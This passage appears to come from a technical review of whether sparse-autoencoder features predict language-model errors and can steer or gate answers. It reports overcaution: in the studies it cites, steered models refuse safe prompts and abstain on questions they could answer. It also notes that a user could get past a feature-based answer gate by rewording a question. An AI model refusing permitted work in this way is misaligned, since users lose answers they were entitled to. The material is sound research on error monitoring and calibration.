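Classifiers trained on the activations of up to 1,000 SAE features, chosen because they were active on the most prompts, separated wrong answers from right ones with a mean AUROC of 0.715 at the last token of the prompt. AUROC varied from 0.63 on FEVER to 0.87 on HaluEval, so a result from HaluEval alone would give too favourable an impression.

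Each classifier was specific to one dataset, and its training prompts included all the templates and answer orders. The 0.715 therefore measures how well the features work on new questions in formats used in training. It doesn't show that a classifier trained on one template or dataset would work on another.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also found that the features predicted errors less well when measured on the tokens of the question (mean AUROC 0.57) than on the answer options (0.66). The question comes before the options, so activations there can't depend on the order of the options or help predict which order will lead to a mistake. The lower AUROC on the question suggests that the features at the last token did more than recognise hard topics, but the evidence is weak because the classifiers used only each feature's highest activation in the question, which is a crude summary of the text.

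The features were better at predicting how undecided a model was than how strongly it favoured the right answer. Nourbakhsh and colleagues measured the second quantity with a margin:

$$m = z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}}$$

Here $z_{\text{right}}$ is the model's score for the right answer's letter, before the scores become probabilities, and $z_{\text{wrong}}$ is its highest score for any other letter. The features typically predicted 28.5% of the variance in output entropy but only 11.7% of the variance in this margin. Patel and colleagues also found much stronger links to uncertainty than to error.

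These models were often confidently wrong. Averaged over the datasets, the 1B model chose the wrong letter on 56% of prompts, and on 52% it gave a wrong letter a probability of at least 70%. For the 4B model, the figures were 41% and 39%. More than nine in ten errors were therefore confident, which would limit any gate that relied on low confidence to detect errors.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues' classifiers separated confident errors from confident right answers with a mean AUROC of 0.739, whereas Patel and colleagues' error-only features predicted errors no better than guessing. But as with Patel and colleagues' shared features, some of this success could come from differences in confidence among answers that all count as confident. Nourbakhsh and colleagues report no comparison with a classifier based on output confidence, so their audit doesn't show whether the features add any information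 beyond that confidence.

### Four artefact scores

An artefact here is a link between a feature and errors that comes from the format or subject of the prompt. To find features with such links, Nourbakhsh and colleagues calculated four scores for each one. Three of them rely on eta-squared, the share of the variation in a feature's activation $A$ that a set of categories accounts for:

$$\eta^2 = \frac{\sum_c n_c(\bar{A}_c - \bar{A})^2}{\sum_i (A_i - \bar{A})^2}$$

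Each category $c$ contains $n_c$ prompts with a mean activation of $\bar{A}_c$, and $\bar{A}$ is the mean over all prompts.

| Score | What it measures |
| --- | --- |
| Option letter | How much activation depends on which letter marks the right answer, for the same question and template |
| Template | How much activation depends on the template, for the same question and answer order |
| Answer order | The share of variation that remains among different orders of the same question in the same template |
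| Text | The strongest link to any one property of the text, such as its length, its subject or the number of options |

The option-letter score is calculated after subtracting the feature's average over all versions of a question in the same template, which removes the effect of the question itself. A feature that is always stronger when the right answer is A will still score highly, and it could predict errors simply because the model is bad at choosing A.

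They then replace each score with its rank among the features tested in the same setting, so 0.90 means a stronger dependence than 90% of those features. They use only the highest of a feature's four ranks, because one strong dependence is enough to create a misleading link to errors. A feature ranked 0.98 for option letter and 0.30 for each of the others would exceed the limit of 0.80, even though its average rank is only 0.47.

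Of 81,304 candidate features, only 2,205 passed this test and the study's other requirements. The count treats each model, layer and dictionary size separately and leaves out measurements that would require knowing the right answer. A feature also had to be linked to errors in at least two datasets, mostly in the same direction, and be active neither too rarely nor almost all the time. Nourbakhsh and colleagues had selected the candidates by their statistical link to errors, margin or entropy. They used descriptions only later, to flag features that seemed to respond to a topic or format.

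A feature could fail this test without being an artefact, so the low pass rate doesn't mean that 97% of the features were artefacts. Ranks are relative, so about a fifth of features must exceed 0.80 on each score even if all the dependences are tiny. If the four scores were independent, 59% of features would fail in any one setting ($1 - 0.8^4$). A feature also had to stay within the limit in every setting that contributed evidence for it, which made passing even harder.

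The test can also reject a feature that does track mistakes. If a model gets a question right when the correct option comes first and wrong when it comes last, a feature that is active only before the mistake will change with the order of the options, which raises its answer-order score. A model also knows more about some subjects than others, so a feature that tracked its ignorance would vary with the subject of the text. Failing the test therefore shows that a feature's link to errors may depend on format or subject, and the feature must be tested on other formats and subjects to find out whether the link holds there.

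### HalluSAE and random features

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also tested a version of HalluSAE, the detector that Chen and colleagues built from 100 features. Across the eight datasets, it predicted errors with a mean AUROC of 0.775, compared with 0.761 for sets of 100 features chosen at random from the active ones.

In the audit, carefully selecting the classifier's 100 features added only 0.014, compared with about 0.17 in Chen and colleagues' test on HaluEval.

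The HalluSAE detector used 711 different features, and 679 of them (95.5%) exceeded the artefact limit in every setting where it used them. Only nine never exceeded it. The ranking system alone can't explain this. About a fifth of the features tested in a setting exceed the limit on each of the four scores, so at most about 80% can exceed it on at least one. For HalluSAE's features, the rate across individual settings was 98.9%.

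The change to multiple-choice questions may explain some of this. The errors in Chen and colleagues' HaluEval data were wrong numbers and names, so their method looked for features that favoured one number or name over another. In the audit, the competing answers were letters, so the same method looked for features that favoured "C" over "A", and those features probably depend on the option letters. The audit also used only two layers in each model, without repeating the original search for the best layers. The 95.5% figure is therefore a reason for caution about using this method on multiple-choice tests, and the original HalluSAE features might do better.

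### Altering the features

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested whether any of the features that passed the filters affect the model's choices. They ranked the features by the strength of their link to errors, kept the top 300, and narrowed these to 55 by how directly each one pushed the model towards the right or wrong letter. They then altered one feature at a time while the model chose a letter, using up to ten prompts from each dataset, chosen because the feature was most active on them. They tried five changes on each prompt: removing the feature, setting it to its average value, and raising it by one, two or four standard deviations.

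The table combines the trials in which they altered features on the tokens of the question or the options.

| | Selected features | Random features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials | 41,280 | 28,545 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 35 (0.189% of wrong answers) | 8 (0.058%) |
| Right answers spoiled | 36 (0.158% of right answers) | 13 (0.089%) |
| Average size of the change in margin | 0.187 | 0.146 |

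Changing the selected features corrected wrong answers about three times as often as changing random ones, a difference of 0.13 percentage points (95% interval 0.02 to 0.26). But corrections were very rare, and changing the selected features made just as many correct answers wrong. The 35 corrections came from only 14 combinations of a feature and a prompt, because several of the five changes could correct the same answer.

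The larger average effect on the margin is partly due to how far each change moved the feature and how many tokens it affected. After adjusting for such differences, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found that the selected features had a clear advantage only on the option tokens. At the last token of the prompt, random features moved the margin more than the selected ones.

The direction of the effects was unstable. Changes towards the right answer and towards the wrong one almost cancelled out, leaving an average shift of 0.002 for the question tokens and −0.005 for the options. When the template or answer order changed, the selected features were not detectably more consistent than random ones in the direction of their effects. The size of the change in margin grew steadily with the strength of the push in 52% of cases, compared with 47% for random features.

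At the last token, HalluSAE's features moved the margin by an average of 1.76, compared with 0.24 for random features. But they corrected only 0.33% of wrong answers there, while random features corrected 0.35%. A large effect on the letters' scores therefore did not indicate that a feature could correct mistakes.

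## Does changing such a feature improve the model's calibration?

A feature can be linked to a model's accuracy without affecting it, as the familiar-name feature was. A feature that becomes active before mistakes may therefore be useless for preventing them, so researchers have to test separately whether raising or lowering it makes the model more careful.

### What would count as an improvement

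Strictly speaking, steering improves calibration if it brings the model's probabilities closer to its accuracy, as Joshi and colleagues' calibration direction did for Phi-2. In most steering studies, the goal is instead to make the model refuse questions it would otherwise get wrong.

Suppose that a model gets $R$ questions right and $W$ wrong. Steering then makes it decline a share $r$ of the first group and a share $w$ of the second. If its other answers stay the same, its accuracy on the questions it still answers is

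$$\frac{R(1-r)}{R(1-r)+W(1-w)}$$

Accuracy on the answered questions rises only if $w$ is larger than $r$. For example, suppose a model gets 60 questions right and 40 wrong. If steering makes it decline 20 of the 40 and 6 of the 60, its accuracy rises from 60% to 73%. If it instead declines 26 questions at random, its accuracy stays at about 60% and it loses about 16 right answers.

A rise in refusals is not necessarily an improvement. When Ferrando and colleagues increased the activation of the unfamiliar-name feature, the model declined to answer even a question about a famous player. Steering can also turn right answers into wrong ones, so researchers need to grade the answers before and after the change.

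Even steering that pushes the model toward declining by the same amount on every question can help, if the model was already closer to declining the questions it would get wrong. Let $m$ be the model's score for declining minus its score for answering. Steering that raises $m$ by $b$ makes the model decline whenever $m$ was above $-b$. This is equivalent to setting a threshold on $m$, which is already available from the output without an SAE. A steering method should therefore have to outperform adding a constant to the score for declining.

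### Two hundred features in Qwen3.6-27B

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino (2026) tested steering on a reasoning model about ten times the size of Gemma 2 2B. He trained an SAE for the model and, like Ferrando and colleagues, looked for features that separated known from unknown names, rather than choosing features by their labels.

The best feature, at layer 31, had an AUROC of 0.814 across different kinds of name. A linear probe at layer 32 reached 0.887, and a simpler probe based on average activations reached 0.859. Vicentino describes the feature and the linear probe as statistically indistinguishable because their 95% intervals overlap (0.731 to 0.898 and 0.823 to 0.941). But the feature's interval is about as wide as 50 known and 50 unknown names would give, and a test of that size could easily miss a real difference of 0.07.

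Steering a single feature had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. Vicentino then removed 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary. This had a large effect, 4 to 8 standard deviations from the average for random sets of the same size. By the usual standard for steering experiments, he had found a mechanism that controls refusals.

He then had Claude check whether the answers were correct. The table gives the results for known names. The last row is 100% minus the published figures, and is presumably mostly refusals.

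| Responses about known names | Before removal | After removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right | 8% | 0% |
| Wrong | 62% | 77% |
| Neither | 30% | 23% |

With the features removed, the model gave more answers, but none of them were right. Vicentino concludes that removing the features induces confabulation. Counting only refusals could have made this look like a success, because the model seemed to decline fewer questions about names it knew. The comparison with random features showed that the effect was specific to the chosen 200, but it couldn't show whether the effect was good.

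The size of the harm is uncertain. Even before the change, the model gave nearly eight wrong answers for each right one, so it had few right answers to lose. The percentages would fit a sample as small as 13 answers, so the fall from 8% to 0% could be a single answer. Either way, there is no sign of better calibration. When Patel and colleagues removed shared features from Llama, the drawback was milder, with confidence rising far more than accuracy.

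### Small effects on calibration error

Miao and colleagues measured the effect of SAE features on calibration error. They picked 300 features by how often each was active and how strongly it correlated with errors in the model's probabilities, without using the features' labels. Removing one feature at a time changed expected calibration error by an average of only 0.0125 percentage points. For the middle half of the features, the change was between −0.005 and +0.028 points.

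They also ranked the features by these effects and steered with the top 50 to 300 together. This didn't improve accuracy or calibration, and often made both worse. With 128 features, accuracy fell by 0.12 points and calibration error rose by 0.14 points. The individual effects were so small that the ranking may mostly reflect noise, which could explain why the top-ranked features didn't help.

Their own method, CORAL, did much better. It starts from the gap between the ideal probability for each answer option and the one the model gives:

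$$r_j = y_j - p_j$$

Here $p_j$ is the model's probability for option $j$, and $y_j$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong. A small neural network learns to predict $r_j$ from the model's activations. CORAL then subtracts the average prediction across the options, which gives $\tilde r_j$, and corrects the probabilities:

$$p'_j \propto \max(p_j + \gamma\,\tilde r_j,\; 0)$$

The number $\gamma$ sets the strength of the correction. On MMLU questions not used in training, calibration error fell from 18.5% to 3.3% for Mistral 7B and from 22.1% to 6.2% for DeepSeek 7B. Accuracy rose by about three points in both models. CORAL also reduced calibration error in most tests on other question sets without retraining.

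CORAL's formula changes the probabilities after the model has computed them, without changing the activations, although Miao and colleagues call this inference-time steering. CORAL's success is therefore evidence that activations can predict errors well enough to correct the output, but not that changing the activations would do the same. The comparison with SAE steering is also uneven, because CORAL learned its correction from thousands of marked questions. Training the same network on SAE features would give a closer comparison.

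### Steering a vision-language model to abstain

In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results for steering with SAE features. Their main model, LLaVA 1.6 Mistral 7B, answers multiple-choice questions about images, with "Unanswerable" as one of the options.

To find suitable features, Hasanov and colleagues created 5,000 answerable questions and 20,000 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions came with the wrong image, asked about an absent object, made a false assumption or lacked the correct option. The researchers kept the unanswerable questions on which the model abstained and the answerable ones it got right, then compared feature activations between the two groups. They therefore selected features by the model's behaviour, without using the features' labels.

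The final method raises three features linked to abstaining, the set $A$, and lowers three linked to answering, the set $C$:

$$x \leftarrow x + g\,\alpha\left(\sum_{j \in A} d_j - \sum_{j \in C} d_j\right)$$

The multiplier $g$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how active the abstention features already are. With the published settings, $g$ is about 0.88 when the features are at their average activation for abstentions, and about 0.12 when they are at their average for right answers. The features therefore help determine when to steer, as well as providing the direction.

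The table shows the results on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. The harmonic mean combines the two accuracies and is low if either is low. Dense steering uses directions from the full activations instead of from an SAE.

| Method | Right on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2 |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5 |
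| Threshold on P(True) | 30.4% | 48.5% | 37.3 |
| Adding 1 to the score for "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3 |
| Adding 2 to the score for "Unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0 |
| Dense steering | 33.1% | 45.2% | 38.2 |
| SAE steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7 |

SAE steering had the best balance, gaining 17 points on unanswerable questions and losing 6 on answerable ones. Steering with random SAE features gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6, so the choice of features mattered.

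However, simpler methods came very close to SAE steering. Adding 2 to the score for "Unanswerable" gave a harmonic mean of 38.0, at the edge of the 95% interval for SAE steering (38.0 to 39.5). Hasanov and colleagues' main comparison used a weaker bias of 1, chosen on separate questions. Picking the bias of 2 after seeing the test results favours the simple method a little, but even so, the SAE's advantage is small.

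Results on a second benchmark, MM-UPD, depended on why a question was unanswerable. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, and a model gets credit only if it answers the first correctly and abstains on the second. When the question didn't fit the image, SAE steering succeeded on 57.6% of pairs, compared with 54.9% for the best threshold on output confidence. When the correct option was missing from the list, steering succeeded on 30.2%, compared with 41.3% for the best threshold. Hasanov and colleagues suggest that their features mainly detect mismatches, and a question with a missing option still fits its image.

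Steering alone averaged 44.4% over the three parts of MM-UPD, below the 48.1% for a threshold on the answer's log-probability. Combining steering with an instruction to abstain raised the score to 49.2%, but the intervals overlap. In a text-only test with Qwen3.5-2B, steering raised the harmonic mean on mathematical questions from 71.1 to 77.6, slightly above the best threshold's 76.1. Steering didn't help on MuSiQue, where the model must combine facts from several passages.

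These tests concern questions that no one could answer from the material provided, which only partly overlap with the questions the model would get wrong. LLaVA failed on 62.5% of the answerable UNK-VQA questions even without steering, and a well-calibrated model would abstain on many of those. But abstentions and wrong answers both lower accuracy on answerable questions, so that measure can't show whether steering turned mistakes into abstentions. It does show that steering reduced the number of right answers by about a sixth.

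Two other studies found that steering can affect false statements. *Where Confabulation Lives* (Ardoin, Cai and Wunder, 2025) steered language models along directions linked to confabulation about unknown entities, which changed their behaviour with little disruption. *Steering LVLMs via Sparse Autoencoder for Hallucination Mitigation* found that, in vision-language models, steering along SAE directions linked to faithful answers reduced false content, while steering along those linked to hallucination increased it. These results are better evidence of control than Vicentino's, but a model can make fewer false statements without declining the right questions.

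### The cost of raising a refusal feature

In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) studied what else changes when a refusal feature is very active. They wanted Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, to decline more harmful requests, so their feature concerns harm rather than ignorance.

They started with the features that were active while the model refused to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. They tested candidates by raising each one's activation and measuring refusals on 250 questions, then kept the feature with the strongest and most consistent effect. In the main experiment, they fixed its activation at 10 or 12. The first two rows below use prompts from WildGuard, a safety benchmark.

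| | No steering | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe prompts declined | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts declined | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| Accuracy on GSM8K | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

The steered model declined far more safe prompts, as one might expect. The falls in accuracy are more surprising because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals on the three question sets. The model simply got more questions wrong, and on MMLU it chose option C much more often than any other. This is especially bad for calibration because steering turns right answers into wrong ones without warning the user.

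The loss of accuracy doesn't seem to come from refusal itself. Raising a feature for Western philosophy could reduce accuracy even more, and in one case the steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. By contrast, a written instruction to consider safety raised Phi-3 Mini's refusals of unsafe prompts to 69.5% and left its accuracy almost unchanged. Raising a refusal feature also lowered accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, from 68% to 59% on MMLU.

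O'Brien and colleagues used a fairly small SAE at an early layer, and a more specific feature might do less harm. They also suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt, which would leave the other answers unaffected. But to prevent factual mistakes, the classifier would have to predict which answers will be wrong, and a system with such a classifier could withhold those answers without steering the model.

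### Do clearer labels make better controls?

A label such as "uncertainty" might at least help researchers choose which feature to steer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, compared interpretability with steering performance across 90 SAEs for three models. They scored each SAE's interpretability by the detection scores of its feature labels, and its steering with AxBench, in which a judge rates whether a steered reply includes the intended concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

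The SAEs' interpretability and steering scores had a Kendall's tau of 0.298, with a 95% interval of 0.16 to 0.42. This means that when SAEs were compared in pairs, the more interpretable one was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, where 50% would mean no association. The association was strongest for SAEs with about 50 active features per token and disappeared for those with several hundred.

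Wang and colleagues then kept only the features that most changed the probability of the model's top token when the features were amplified. This more than doubled the average steering score in each model, although the scores stayed below 0.4 out of 2. Among these features, tau fell to 0.08, which is not clearly different from zero. The test used general concepts, so a strong effect on the model's confidence seems to indicate that a feature is influential rather than that it represents uncertainty.

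These figures compare whole SAEs, so they don't show how the clarity of one feature's label relates to that feature's effect. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) looked at individual features and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took their labels from people rather than a language model, by matching features of Gemma 2 9B with the tags on posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After removing features with little effect on the model's output, they kept the 50 best matches for each site.

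SAE steering did much better than AxBench had reported when it used these labels and a steering strength tuned for each feature. For several sites, it came close to LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training small additional matrices. It still did worse than asking the model to write about the topic. Removing the filter that excluded features with little effect made only a modest difference, so careful labelling seems to account for much of the gain.

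Even so, Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products. Their labels were also topics such as baseball, which a judge can recognise in a reply. The same test would work poorly for a feature labelled "uncertainty", because a model could get a perfect score for the concept by hedging its right answers as much as its wrong ones.

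## What are the risks of letting such a feature decide when a model answers?

A gate uses a feature's activation to decide whether the model answers. Once the model has read the question, the system compares the feature's activation at one layer with a threshold. If the activation is below the threshold, the model answers. If it is above, the system can abstain, have the model search for the information first, or hand the question to a person.

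A feature that is useless for steering a model could still help decide when the model answers. That depends on how many errors the feature catches, how many correct answers it blocks, and whether it performs as well once people start using the system.

### A gate for 1,000 questions

Suppose a model gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, and a feature has an AUROC of 0.73, like Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" feature. If the feature's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for right and wrong answers, the two averages are $d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(0.73) = 0.87$ standard deviations apart.

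A threshold at the average score of the wrong answers catches half of them. The number of right answers above that threshold is

$$800 \times \bigl(1 - \Phi(0.87)\bigr) \approx 154$$

The model then gives 746 answers, of which 100 are wrong. To catch 90% of the errors, the threshold has to be 1.28 standard deviations lower.

| Gate | Errors caught | Right answers withheld | Coverage | Wrong among answers given |
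| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 20.0% |
| AUROC 0.73, catching half | 100 | 154 | 75% | 13.4% |
| AUROC 0.73, catching 90% | 180 | 529 | 29% | 6.9% |
| AUROC 0.80, catching half | 100 | 94 | 81% | 12.4% |

Most of the answers that the first gate withholds are correct. Raising the AUROC to 0.80 means 60 fewer correct answers are withheld, but it lowers the error rate among the answers given by only one percentage point, because the model still gives 100 wrong answers.

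The best threshold depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If an answer's score is $t$ standard deviations above the average for right answers, the odds that it is wrong are

$$\frac{200}{800}\,e^{\,dt - d^2/2}$$

An answer exactly at the first threshold ($t = 0.87$) has odds of 0.36 to 1 of being wrong, so withholding it makes sense only if a wrong answer does at least 2.7 times as much harm as withholding a right one. At the stricter threshold ($t = -0.41$), a wrong answer would have to be at least 8.3 times as harmful.

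The harm of a false alarm depends on what the system does next. If it abstains, the user loses a right answer. If it searches, the model may still give the right answer, but later. If it passes the flagged questions to a person, that person must handle 254 questions, 154 of which the model would have got right.

### Errors that don't activate the feature

A gate that uses a typical SAE feature would be less adjustable than the bell curves make it look, because such a feature is inactive most of the time. If its activation is zero for both a right answer and a wrong one, no threshold can separate them.

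For example, a feature that is active before 50% of wrong answers and 4% of right ones also has an AUROC of 0.73. A gate using this feature catches 100 errors and withholds only 32 right answers, much better than the first gate. But catching the other 100 errors would require withholding every answer. Anyone planning a gate therefore needs to know how often the feature is active before wrong answers, as well as its AUROC.

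The hedging feature that Kazei found in Qwen was inactive before 88% of wrong answers, so a gate based on it would have missed those errors. The features that Nourbakhsh and colleagues chose to alter at the last token of the prompt had a median activation frequency of about 0.13%, so a gate based on a typical one would act on about one in 1,000 questions. The HalluSAE features in the same audit had a median of 58%, but nearly all of them failed the artefact test.

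Any feature that responds to missing knowledge may miss errors that a model makes despite having the knowledge. *HACK* (2025) takes questions that a model consistently answers correctly when asked directly, and tests whether prompts with the same meaning can make it answer wrongly. It focuses on cases where the model is highly certain of the wrong answer. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found that existing methods for reducing false answers did little against high-certainty errors. An "unknown" feature would probably be inactive before many of these errors, but neither paper shows this.

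Output confidence may not catch these errors either. In Kazei's tests, Qwen's average token probability was about 0.90 for right answers and 0.86 for wrong ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Its five most confident wrong answers averaged about 0.95.

### Right answers that the gate withholds

Any realistic gate will withhold some correct answers, as Patel and colleagues' gate for Llama did at every threshold. Researchers also use a model's own abstentions to find features, but the model may abstain for reasons other than not knowing the answer.

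*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to the prompt made models much less accurate, because they chose it on questions they could answer. The models' written reasoning changed far less. In versions of Olmo 3 7B, the middle layers still favoured the right answer, but the later layers overrode it.

A feature chosen by comparing abstentions with answers could respond to this override. Hasanov and colleagues measured their features after the model had read all the options, including "Unanswerable", but they used only abstentions on questions that really were unanswerable, so their features are less likely to have this problem. A gate built from a model's ordinary refusals would lack this safeguard and might withhold answers the model had already worked out.

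The losses may also fall mainly on certain users. Suppose questions on one subject score one standard deviation higher than the rest, for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. The first gate would then withhold 55% of the right answers on that subject, compared with 19% elsewhere. For example, a gate that used the hackathon team's feature for rare genetic disorders could withhold good answers from the patients who have the most trouble finding information.

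If a group's questions score a standard deviation lower, the gate catches only 16% of the model's errors on those questions instead of half. This could happen to Serbian speakers, since Karne found that many features failed to fire on Serbian sentences, especially in Cyrillic. Neither study tested a gate, so these effects on groups of users are inferences.

### Thresholds that drift

A threshold can stop working even if the feature ranks answers as well as before. Suppose the scores for a new set of questions are all half a standard deviation lower or higher, perhaps because the questions are longer. The feature's AUROC is still 0.73 and the model still gets 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, but a different number of answers now cross the first gate's threshold.

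| Change in all scores | Errors caught | Right answers withheld | Wrong among answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half a standard deviation lower | 62 | 69 | 15.9% |
| None | 100 | 154 | 13.4% |
| Half a standard deviation higher | 138 | 286 | 10.7% |

A feature's threshold depends on the questions used to set it. Heindrich and colleagues fitted a scale and an offset for each answerability feature on SQuAD, which fixed its threshold, and kept both when they moved to other datasets. Performance dropped on BoolQ, which could be because the features ranked the questions less accurately, because the thresholds were misplaced, or both. When they chose and fitted features on BoolQ instead, performance on the other datasets was often considerably worse.

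Further training could also cause drift, because it can change how a feature behaves. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) compared one feature across versions of the same model and found an activation pattern that was prominent after chat training but much weaker in the base model. Chat training is a bigger change than a routine update, though, and the feature was unrelated to factual errors. No study seems to have set a threshold for an error-predicting feature and retested it after further training, so this risk is inferred.

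Switching to a different model may mean searching for a feature again. Heindrich and colleagues tried some of the SAEs available for Llama 3 and found no answerability features.

Using the gate also makes drift harder to notice, because nobody sees the answers it withholds. One remedy is to let a small random sample of questions bypass the gate and grade the answers. This gives an up-to-date estimate of how many errors the gate catches and how many correct answers it withholds.

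### Features that stay inactive on matching text

A feature can also fail to activate on text that clearly fits its label. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on text similar to its known examples. They gave a language model 15 passages that activate a feature and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The feature's sensitivity score was the share of these new passages that activated it. The model wasn't given the feature's label, so a bad label couldn't lower the score.

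One test measured how often a sample of features from a million-feature SAE for Gemma 2 2B activated on new passages that matched their labels. Most features did well, including most of those with good label scores. But of the 1,347 features with a label score of at least 0.9, a strict threshold, 82 (about 6%) activated on no more than half of the new passages, and 23 on no more than a fifth.

People compared the new passages with the original examples without knowing where each passage came from. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Faults in the new passages therefore do not explain the failures.

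The 6% may be too low for the whole SAE, because Tian and colleagues left out nearly four-fifths of the features they had sampled. These features were too rare in the text sample or often failed to activate on shortened versions of their own examples.

Feature absorption is one known cause of low sensitivity. Training rewards an SAE for using few features, so a general feature such as "mathematics" may be inactive when a more specific one, such as "algebra", is active. Similarly, a general "unknown" feature could be inactive on a question about an undisclosed diagnosis if the SAE has a narrower feature for medical secrecy.

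In TopK SAEs specifically, a feature can also become inactive because other features' scores rise above its own, even if its own score has barely changed. These SAEs keep only the $k$ features with the highest scores for each input and set the rest to zero. Kazei's SAE for Qwen is of this type, with $k = 50$.

In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often SAE features stay active when someone rewords a text without changing its meaning. They trained SAEs on GPT-2 and compared rare features, active 0.5% to 5% of the time, with common ones, active at least half the time. Rare features stayed active after rewording 65% of the time in an SAE with 3,072 features and $k = 32$, and 58.5% of the time in one with 12,288 features and $k = 128$. Common features stayed active more than 95% of the time in both.

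Huang and colleagues varied the number of features and $k$ separately to find out which was responsible. Raising $k$ from 32 to 128 reduced the average sensitivity of rare features from 64.5% to 49.7%, while the number of features made little difference. A higher $k$ also improved reconstruction, so a developer who chose an SAE for its low reconstruction error could end up with less reliable rare features.

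When a sentence was reworded, 94% of the active features closest to the cutoff became inactive, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. One feature fell from 128th, the last active rank, to 155th.

The wider SAE's rare features had a sensitivity of only 46.7% on texts that Huang and colleagues had not used to develop their method. Training the SAE so that active features still ranked above their closest competitors after a text was reworded raised this to 55.5%. Sensitivity varied between models. Without the extra training, it was 93% for the wider SAE's rare features in Qwen 2.5 1.5B and 65% in Gemma 2 9B, where the extra training did not help.

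If a gate relied on a feature with a sensitivity of 46.7%, rewording a question would switch the gate off more often than not, so a user could get a withheld answer by rephrasing the question. This is also an inference, since neither study looked specifically at uncertainty features. Huang and colleagues averaged the model's activations over a whole text, whereas a gate usually uses a single token. Their averages also exclude features with an activation frequency below 0.5%, and two of the three "uncertainty" features from Neuronpedia described earlier are rarer than that.

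Using the feature's score before the cutoff would avoid sudden drop-outs, because that score changes smoothly. But the usual labelling methods use only activations that pass the cutoff, so the label might not describe the lower scores that the gate would then use.

### How a readable label can mislead an operator

The message "withheld because the model is uncertain" makes it seem already known how often the feature's score predicts a mistake. If the message were "score above 4.2", the operator would have to find that out. In the first worked example, the "uncertain" message would appear for 100 wrong answers and 154 right ones, and another 100 wrong answers would get through with no message.

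The danger is that people stop checking the answers that pass the gate. Suppose a reviewer would have caught 60% of the model's 200 errors, leaving 80. If the organisation replaces the reviewer with the gate, 100 errors remain. This risk is inferred, since no study appears to have measured how feature labels affect operators' trust. But there is good evidence that the labels can mislead.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) describes a feature that responds to particular words, including "eggs", "students" and "sharing". These words are common in word problems, so the feature's strongest examples look like step-by-step reasoning, such as a passage working out how many toys a boy shares with his siblings. But the feature was also strongly active on a sentence saying that the main ingredient in a recipe is organic eggs. Similarly, a feature that responded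 to the vocabulary of police reports could look convincingly like an "uncertainty" feature.

Two signals with the same accurate description can also work differently. Che and Li calculated a direction for known and unknown names in Llama 3.1 8B and another in Gemma 2 2B, by subtracting average activations. In Llama, copying the direction's value from an unknown name to a known one strongly increased refusals, but copying it from a known name to an unknown one had little effect. In Gemma, the swap from known to unknown had the stronger effect. A label such as "unknown name" would fit both directions, but an operator couldn't learn from it how the model uses either one.

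An operator might also take comfort from a formal certificate for the SAE. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, developed one that tests whether an SAE preserves enough of a model's predictive behaviour. They replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and use the result to put an upper limit on the original model's expected loss:

$$R(M) \le R(h) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

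$R(M)$ is the original model's loss on new text. $R(h)$ is the loss after the replacement, using only features that were active in a calibration sample. The reconstruction changes the loss by $\epsilon$ on average, and $\eta$ is the chance that a new text needs a feature missing from that sample. $\Delta$ is the width of the range of possible losses. An SAE is certified if this limit, plus a margin for sampling error, is lower than the loss from giving every token the same probability.

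In Llama 3 8B, the SAEs at layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 were certified, but those at layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not be certified with any amount of data. Even certification is a low standard. When the model ran on the layer 20 SAE's reconstruction, its top prediction matched the original only 36% of the time.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their method does not address the meaning of individual features. An SAE could therefore pass or fail certification regardless of whether its "uncertainty" feature is labelled correctly or predicts errors. The certificate concerns average loss on ordinary web text, and a feature active only before rare mistakes would hardly affect that average.

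### The case for using a gate

One advantage of a gate is speed. Patel and colleagues' gate can decide at layer 18 of 32, so when it withholds an answer, the model could skip about 40% of the layers needed to compute output entropy and would not have to generate the answer. The gate saves much more computation compared with semantic entropy, which needs several complete answers to each question. However, a linear probe at the same layer would be just as fast.

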